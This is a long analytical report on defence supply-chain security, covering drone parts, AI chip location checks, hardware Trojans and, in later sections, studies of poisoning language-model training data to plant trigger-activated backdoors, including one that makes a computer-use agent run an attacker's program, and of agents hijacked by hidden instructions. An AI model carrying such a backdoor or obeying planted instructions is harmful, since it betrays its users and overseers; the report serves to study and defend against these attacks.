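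China's own controls also fail to stop some parts from reaching Ukraine through Poland, but Beijing has the advantage of being able to favour one side. Tollast reports that China shipped $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia in the first half of 2024, 72 times as much as Kyiv bought directly. That comparison excludes Ukraine's purchases through third countries, so it overstates the gap between what the two armies received.

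Controls should work better on products with few makers and no close substitute, particularly if the seller can check where they end up. Advanced AI processors have fewer makers and close substitutes than motors do, which is one reason for proposals to make chips report their location. Controls on small modules already sold in large numbers can delay purchases and make them more expensive, but are unlikely to stop them.

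### American rules on foreign drones

Section 848 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 forbids the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones, or drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras, gimbals (stabilising camera mounts), ground control systems or operating software. The Pentagon lists compliant drones and parts on its Blue List. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 extended a similar ban to other federal agencies.

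The 2020 law focuses on parts that handle data or control the aircraft, so it mainly addresses tampering and supplier control. It does not name motors or batteries, where the danger is that supplies will be cut off. An American drone could therefore comply with the law and still depend on a Chinese battery plant, as Skydio's did. The separate ban on Chinese magnets covers part of this gap, subject to the exceptions and waivers described earlier.

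On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made drones and their critical components, including motors and batteries, to its list of equipment that poses a security risk. New models on that list cannot get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States. The decision covers products from allies as well as from China. It does not ground drones that people already own or stop sales of models the FCC had approved earlier. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones and components on the Blue List, and products that count as domestic under the Buy American Act, until 1 January 2027.

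The FCC's decision left older models on sale, so its effect should grow as those models age and foreign makers cannot replace them. The decision gives American manufacturers a more protected home market, but they still have to find parts. By mid-2025 the price of high-end infrared camera modules in the United States had risen from $400–500 to more than $1,500, largely because of Chinese licensing. Manufacturers may also struggle to prove where their chips come from. Tollast cites a 2024 survey of 200 companies in which 44 per cent could not say whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

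American military drones remain expensive. The Army's budget for fiscal year 2026 priced a set of six FPV drones with a controller and goggles at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. Ukrainian prices of under $500 often exclude control equipment and explosives, so the true gap is smaller than it appears. The Army wanted to pay less than $2,000 per drone. An American executive told Tollast that matching the lowest prices without Chinese parts would be hard unless production grew enormously.

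As of July 2025, three leading American manufacturers together made about 48,000 small drones a year. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said his country could make up to 200,000 FPV drones a month, which would match that annual output in about a week. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme is meant to help close the gap by ordering thousands of cheap attack drones, and it has selected two of the Ukrainian companies that build without Chinese components, according to Defence24. As with magnets, large, regular orders would do more for American output than another import ban. The Pentagon could also ask for a second source of batteries and motors before it approves a drone, which would have revealed Skydio's supply weakness before Beijing exploited it.

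## Hidden functions in chips and the dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20. Nvidia had designed this AI processor for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. The regulator did not name the experts or publish any technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", Fortune (2025) reported.

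China was now raising the same concern about American chips that American officials usually raise about Chinese parts. Its claim about tracking had some basis. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Nvidia's documents describe a secret key inside the chip that lets it prove its identity, and the company had already acknowledged that it could build a system to report location. But this doesn't show that Nvidia had hidden such a system in the H20, and nobody has publicly shown that the chip has a remote shut-off.

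The regulator also cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. That part was true.

### How a chip can show where it is

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate an AI chip, because the signals are easy to fake and often do not reach the inside of a data centre. Most proposals rely on timing instead. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 2 milliseconds gives:

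greatest possible distance = (2 ms × 200 km/ms) ÷ 2 = 200 km

If a chip licensed for Malaysia answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in under 25 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen, because a reply from some 2,500 kilometres away would take at least that long. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, and slowing it down would look suspicious. A more serious attack is to extract the chip's key and use it to let a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. This would take highly specialised tools, which a determined government might have.

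The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, estimates that the method is accurate to about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. Timing also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia over the internet without failing the check.

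Checking the chips' locations would be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the checks would require 100 to 500 servers. Each would cost about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. By comparison, a single smuggling operation described by AI Frontiers moved $300 million worth of AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

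### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A July 2025 draft, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department a year to require location verification for exported AI chips. Exporters could use timing checks, regular inspections, or certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips.

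The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that by 9 December it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Two companion bills would block sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

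Supporters of location checks argue that the Commerce Department cannot enforce export controls if it cannot track chips after the first sale. CNAS estimated that smugglers took 100,000 controlled processors into China in 2024, with a range of tens of thousands to a million. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Huang acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Location checks would not stop a shipment, but a small team of inspectors could use them to decide where to look.

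The industry's main public objection has been feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's actions support his account. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its processors would have to use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for verifying a chip's identity and location. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 processors, according to Martin's *Nvidia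 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

### Is a built-in control itself a weakness?

Nvidia's security objection is more substantial. In August 2025 its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a shut-off built into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who stole or guessed the means of using it could stop every machine containing the chip, including those of the American armed forces and their allies. Because the shut-off would be in the hardware, the chip's owner could not remove it.

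Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a spare key for the authorities, which the US government promoted from 1993. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but block government access by guessing a 16-bit check value, which has only 65,536 possibilities. The Clipper Chip is therefore also a warning to supporters of location checks, because the people it was meant to catch could evade the control.

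A location check is much less dangerous than a shut-off, because someone who broke the check could learn or falsify a chip's rough position but could not stop the chip working. The CAIS Action Fund says that the bill forbids shut-offs. The July 2025 draft does not prohibit them; it says only that nothing in the act should be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch". The bill as first introduced also told the department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether such a study might lead to shut-offs.

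Foreign customers may object even to a harmless check. Nvidia's software is open source, so they can inspect it, but it sends reports from inside their data centres and gives an American company and its government some control as the supplier. If enough customers switched to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei for that reason, the United States would lose influence over them. Huawei's chips are still less capable than Nvidia's and harder to get in quantity, so few customers are likely to switch soon.

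### How a hardware Trojan works

Unlike Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced, a hardware Trojan is a function that somebody has concealed in a chip. It generally consists of a trigger, which is a circuit that waits for a rare condition, and a payload, which produces the harmful effect when that condition occurs. The condition might be a particular number passing through the chip, a sequence of commands or a count of operating hours. The payload might leak an encryption key, make random numbers predictable or stop the chip.

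An attacker could add a circuit to a radar's signal-processing chip to compare incoming data with a secret 64-bit number. For years the two never match, and the radar works normally. Then an enemy aircraft transmits a signal that the radar converts into that number, and the circuit blanks the display. The chip needs no internet connection because the trigger arrives through the radar's antenna.

A circuit that recognises one fixed 64-bit number needs only about 500 transistors. A large AI processor has about 80 billion, so a trigger of this kind would account for one transistor in 160 million. For *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a working chip with an even smaller trigger, which was little more than a capacitor. Each time a program performed an unusual operation, the capacitor gained some charge, and when it was full the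 program got control of the processor.

An attacker can tamper with a chip's design, layout file or fabrication, or act at a later stage. A packaging plant could add a second die inside the casing, and a dealer could swap genuine chips for altered ones.

Comparing a finished chip with the designer's original file can reveal whether someone altered the layout on its way to the factory, but not whether the design included a malicious block from the start, since the block would then appear in both.

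### Why ordinary testing misses a Trojan

Factory tests look for manufacturing defects. A machine feeds the chip chosen inputs and checks the outputs, and it has no reason to try a secret number that the attacker picked. Random inputs help only if the number is short. A trigger of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a tester that runs 100 million random tests a second needs on average:

time to hit the trigger = 2ⁿ ÷ 100,000,000 seconds

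| Length of trigger | Average time to hit it |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 32 bits | 43 seconds |
| 40 bits | 3 hours |
| 48 bits | 33 days |
| 64 bits | 5,800 years |

Each extra bit in the trigger doubles the search time but requires only a few more transistors. A thousand testers working in parallel would still need nearly six years for a 64-bit trigger. They would also have to detect the effect, which is hard if the payload leaks a key slowly instead of crashing the chip. Random inputs would not set off a trigger that counts operating hours, because no factory tests a chip for a year before selling it.

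### A test feature or a backdoor?

The best-known public finding of a hidden function in a military-grade chip dates from 2012. Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs examined the ProASIC3, a customer-configurable chip designed by the American company Actel. *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* describes how they sent commands to the chip's test port and measured tiny changes in its power use. They found undocumented commands and extracted a key that unlocked them. They wrote that an attacker with that key could read a customer's protected design, alter it or disable the chip.

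Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security. It said the function was an internal facility for factory testing and was disabled in all shipped devices. Customers could re-enable it only with their own passcode, and could choose a setting that blocked it altogether.

The researchers showed that the chip had an undocumented way in and demonstrated a method for getting its key. They had no evidence that anyone in China had planted the function, although early news coverage blamed China, and the chip was an American design. Microsemi's account of the function's purpose is believable, since chipmakers do need test access. The danger remains, however, because a test facility that an outsider can open works as a backdoor whatever its designer intended.

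### Counterfeits and solar inverters

Fake chips are far easier to find than Trojans. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported in May 2012 that it had uncovered about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the Pentagon's supply chain in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. It traced over 100 of these cases to their source, and more than 70 per cent led to China. In a separate test, GAO investigators posed as a company and bought 16 military-grade parts online, none of which was genuine.

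Most counterfeiters want money. They strip old chips from scrapped circuit boards, sand off the markings and print new ones, so that they can sell a worn-out part as new or a civilian part as military. Buyers often discover such chips when they break. The equipment maker L-3 found fake memory chips in cockpit displays for military transport aircraft after the failure rate rose from 8.5 to 27 per cent, a rise that a well-made Trojan would not cause.

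The committee's findings show that unvetted parts can reach military aircraft through ordinary dealers. A hostile state could try to send sabotaged chips by that route, though the findings do not prove that anyone has. Congress responded by making contractors responsible for detecting counterfeits and, generally, for the cost of replacing them. Buying from the original manufacturer or its authorised dealers prevents most of the problem, but that is hard for parts that manufacturers no longer make.

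The evidence is thinner for Chinese solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for the electricity grid. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who took inverters and batteries apart had found communication devices not listed in the product documents in some inverters, and cellular radios in some batteries. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, did not name the manufacturers and could not establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined.

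The Reuters report does not prove sabotage. An unlisted radio could be there for sabotage, for remote maintenance, or because the manufacturer uses one circuit board in several models and keeps poor records. Nobody has published the software from one of these radios or a recording of one sending anything suspicious. Annett, Hanson and Giordano (2025), in *Major Concerns About Microelectronics*, nevertheless treat the report as proof of sabotage, describe the parts as "a latent kill switch" and call for a ban on making critical military chip systems offshore.

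A saboteur might not need a secret radio, because many inverters already connect to their manufacturer over the internet for monitoring and updates. This ordinary supplier access can be enough to turn equipment off. Reuters also reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers.

Publicly proven cases of a deliberate Trojan inside a chip that reached customers are very rare. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny spy chips on Super Micro's circuit boards. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied it, and nobody has produced such a board. Intelligence agencies might keep real discoveries secret, so the scarcity of public cases is only weak evidence that Trojans do not exist. But attackers can also take control of a supplier, which is easier than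 redesigning a chip. Israeli intelligence hid explosives in the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024 before front companies sold them to Hezbollah.

### Trusting the factory or measuring the chip

One way to guard against hidden functions in chips is to vet the people and facilities that make them. The Pentagon accredits trusted suppliers after checking their ownership, staff and security, and American authorities can prosecute anyone at these suppliers who tampers with a design. This makes an attack at the factory harder and riskier, but a single bribed employee may still succeed, and a factory where no one tampers with the chips will still reproduce a Trojan that was already in the design.

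Accreditation also limits the choice of technology. GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's trusted plants, stopped developing the most advanced chips in 2018. A buyer who insisted on those plants could not get a processor comparable to the H20.

The other school assumes that any factory may be compromised and demands that the chip itself be measured. Since about 2020 the Pentagon has promoted a version of this idea called "quantifiable assurance". Imaging gives the most direct evidence. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the designer's layout.

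In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether imaging can reveal changes to a chip. One team made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, and another found 37 of them. The three it missed were all in the most modern chip, which had the smallest features and was made with a 28-nanometre process already more than ten years old. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit elements, few enough for people to check by hand. The results are encouraging for the older chips common in weapons, but less so for advanced AI processors, whose features are much smaller.

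Imaging destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. If an attacker altered the layout before production, every chip has the Trojan and one is enough. If a dealer slipped one altered chip into every thousand, the odds are poor:

chance of catching one in 100 samples = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

A 95 per cent chance would require nearly 3,000 samples, which at $10,000 a chip would mean destroying $30 million worth of processors.

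Power measurement leaves the chip intact, so a buyer can test every one. A Trojan's added circuits draw a little more current, and a computer compares each chip's current pattern with that of chips known to be clean. In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues detected simulated Trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit. A 500-transistor trigger in a large AI processor is 160 million times smaller than the processor, and normal variation between chips would probably hide its current. The method also needs a clean reference chip, which does not exist if the Trojan was in the original design.

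Split manufacture combines the two approaches. An advanced foreign factory makes the transistors, and a trusted one adds the upper layers of wiring, so that no one at the foreign factory sees the complete circuit or knows where a Trojan would be useful. However, layout software tends to place connected parts close together. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this tendency to guess 96 per cent of the missing connections in test circuits correctly, as they report in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013). Designers can disguise the connections, but this makes the chip somewhat slower and larger. The two factories must also align their work to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre, and few companies offer such a service.

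Using both approaches makes sense for chips that the Pentagon designs itself, because it owns the layout, orders small numbers and can spare a few samples for destructive testing. Checking a commercial processor is much harder, because the designer keeps the layout secret and an image of the chip is of little use without a layout to compare it to. The Chinese regulator would face the same obstacle if it tried to check Nvidia's denial by taking an H20 apart.

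An operator who cannot inspect a chip can still restrict what a hidden function could do. Lockheed Martin did this when it disconnected its Chinese-made robots from the internet. A data centre that blocked all network connections to and from its H20 servers would prevent remote tracking and shutdown, but it would lose remote updates and could not rent the chips to outside customers. A trigger hidden in the data that the chips process could also still activate a hidden function.

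## Experiments on poisoning the training data of language models

A backdoor in an AI model resembles a hardware Trojan because it stays inactive until a trigger arrives. An attacker can create one without access to the finished product by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with a chosen behaviour. When the developer trains the model on a mix of clean and poisoned examples, the model learns to respond normally to ordinary inputs but differently when the trigger is present. Tests on ordinary inputs therefore give normal results.

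### A sticker on a stop sign

Much of the research on such backdoors goes back to an experiment with road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a model to recognise American signs after adding mislabelled copies of training pictures with a small sticker on the sign. With any of three stickers, the model read more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed limits. On signs without stickers, its average accuracy was at most three percentage points below the 90 per cent of a model trained only on the original pictures. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, the model labelled it a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

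The backdoor partly survived retraining. When the researchers adapted the tampered model to Swedish signs, using only clean pictures, it recognised 74.9 per cent of ordinary signs but 61.6 per cent of signs with the sticker, a drop of 13.3 points. The sticker lowered an untampered model's accuracy by only 2.5 points. A buyer who downloads a model and adapts it can therefore inherit a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues acted as an outside firm hired to train the model, so they could alter as much of the data as they liked. In a companion test on handwritten digits, the attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10 per cent of the data, but no outsider could write that large a share of the public web.

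### The 250-document experiment

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison.

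In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (essentially the individual weights). The models normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, but some of the smaller ones received half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times.

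Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour they chose because they could measure it without further training. They tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of its output, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 already means visibly worse text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

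A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so for the largest model:

poisoned tokens = 250 × 1,680 = 420,000

share of the training text = 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 per cent

| Model size | Training text | Documents needed if the attack took 0.1% of the text | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
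| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Hypothetical larger model | 15 trillion | 8.9 million | 0.000003% |

In the experiment, the attacker's work did not grow between the smallest and largest models tested. It would have grown about 22-fold if the attack needed a fixed share of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. The last row of the table is an extrapolation far beyond their tests. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is still enough at that scale, larger training sets help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web also collects more pages that strangers can edit.

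The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught two existing models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack on one of them, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

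In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the dataset, not writing enough of them. It adds that earlier research found more complex backdoors, such as those that make a model write insecure code, harder to plant than those that make it produce gibberish.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a behaviour that could do real damage. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Poisoned documents in the pretraining text linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the same backdoor could first steal files and later delete them.

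One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each task and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded in 92.7 per cent of tasks with the file path and 10.5 per cent with the rare string. The model almost never issued the harmful command without a trigger.

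The attack was more effective on larger models. When the file path was the trigger, the attack succeeded in 13.1 per cent of tasks for the smallest model and 51.9 per cent for the middle one. All three models had trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the larger ones apparently learned more from the poisoned text. But the largest had only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

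Planting the command also took many more poisoned documents than planting the gibberish did. A share of 0.1 per cent meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 in a single run with the rare string, success fell from 20 per cent of tasks to 1.4 per cent. The 250 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a dangerous backdoor would need. Hu and colleagues also planted only one fixed command and did not test whether poisoning could teach a model to hide a different flaw in each program it writes.

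### Does clean data wash the poison out?

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean training data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

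Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists helped the model associate German with the name Michael rather than with number lists. When every example contained both, either could have been the cue for German. Adding number lists without the German influence left only the name as a consistent cue. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data, and adding unrelated examples weakened the effect. None of the lists contained a German word, so a person checking them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

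After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The evidence is mixed on whether this removes the effects of poisoned data. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, three stages of clean training barely affected the file-path backdoor, whose success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage, 91.3 after the second and 92.7 after the third. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training did disable a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2 per cent) was enough to make a model answer harmful requests over 90 per cent of the time when the trigger was present, but the backdoor stopped working after a later round of clean training on people's preferences between answers.

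Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a general bias, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus, instead of a backdoor. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training text shifted the preferences of their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest model's shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points, so the larger model recovered better in this case.

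These results may differ because clean training corrects only the behaviour it covers. Training a model to answer ordinary questions can weaken a bias that affects those answers, and training it to refuse harmful requests can override a backdoor that permits them. But clean training may never include a case that involves a rule about one unusual file path. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and a developer should not count on later training to clean a model.

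### From a web page into the dataset

Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in a training dataset. They simulated the process and posted nothing on real sites. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4 per cent had comments. Extraction software kept 71.9 per cent of the comments they inserted, and 5.5 per cent of the pages with those comments then passed a developer's quality filters:

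chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. They could automate the posting, although some sites would block it. Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed the kind of nonsense Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived.

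### The Pravda network

The best-known real attempt to influence AI models through their training data comes from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pulse-Z relayed a later count of up to 23,000 articles a day. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the sites seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The group called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

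In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation to four chatbots, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Eight per cent of the answers cited Pravda sites, and most of those warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation.

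Nearly all the citations came in response to very narrow questions that reputable media had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", or topics with little reliable information, more than manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their sample was small, but their criticisms are good reasons not to treat a third as the normal rate.

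Chatbots that search the web can also repeat propaganda that was never in their training data. A company can fix that by blocking the site, but it cannot easily remove what a model has already learned. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for Pravda material in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all of these were in one monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002 per cent of it.

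DFRLab could not test whether models had absorbed these pages, because the open-weight model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained on text up to December 2023, before most of the pages existed. When DFRLab supplied the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model completed the article almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from the website of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is fair if it means that the data contains propaganda, but the tests do not show that the propaganda biased a model's answers.

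DFRLab cites the 250-document result as a reason for alarm, but that experiment planted a response to a trigger, and Pravda articles contain no trigger. The bias that Graf and colleagues planted is a closer comparison, and most of it faded after fine-tuning in their larger models. Filtering is still an easy precaution. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a European language model removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their data.

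### Who could reach military training data

An image recognition model for a military drone can start from a general model trained on web pictures and then train on military images. Almost anyone could tamper with the web pictures. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of the public dataset's roughly 400 million images, for about $60. The experiment with Swedish road signs showed that a backdoor can survive adaptation to a new task.

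Far fewer people could reach the military images, mainly the staff and contractors who collect and label them. An enemy can influence what a drone's cameras film but not how an analyst labels the pictures, so a dishonest labeller could do more with a few hundred images than an outsider with thousands. The backdoor would be easy to set off, since a pattern painted on a vehicle's roof could serve as the trigger.

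Some intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network for signs of attack, keep learning from the traffic they monitor, so anyone who can send data to the network can influence their training. Gu and colleagues describe earlier research in which planted traffic made one such system miss attacks and raise false alarms. Another learned to treat harmless traffic as hostile, which could lead it to block legitimate users. On a closed military network, the attacker would first need an insider or a foothold. Operators can restrict training to traffic that someone has checked, but the system will then be slower to learn about new attacks.

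Coding assistants learn from public code and technical documents, so anyone who publishes either can try to poison them. Contractors who write examples for fine-tuning have more direct access. Souly and colleagues note that hostile actors could infiltrate contracting firms, though researchers have studied this route less. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment with few permissions and having a person approve risky commands. These precautions work whatever the trigger is. The command they tested would also fail on a closed network, because the agent could not reach the attacker's server, but an assistant there could still write insecure code.

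No poisoned military AI model is publicly known, and researchers planted all the backdoors described here in their own models. As with hardware Trojans, the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. A buyer would therefore want to know what data a model's developer used. RUSI notes that existing defence requirements only partly cover the data choices made by suppliers further up the supply chain. An armed force can control who labels its own images, but it usually has to trust that a downloaded model's training data is sound.

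## Chinese open-weight models and the American rules for buying AI

Defence contractors often cannot use a hosted AI model for sensitive work because classified networks are not connected to the internet. They can instead run an open-weight model on their own computers inside the closed network and train it further on their own manuals or code.

The strongest open-weight models now come from China. Leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private because they make their money by selling access, though they have released some open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI give away the weights of many of their models, which helps them win foreign users who would not send data to a server in China. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and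 September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, the main risk for a contractor is a weakness or hidden behaviour already in them.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, tests AI models for the government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

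The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. DeepSeek's models were also easier to misuse. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often on average as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

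CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a harmful request so that the model does not refuse it. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Hijacking is the more serious weakness for a defence contractor, because its own staff have little reason to ask for malware, while an agent that sorts suppliers' emails constantly processes text written by outsiders. On a closed network, a hijacked agent could not send passwords to an outsider, but it could still delete or alter files.

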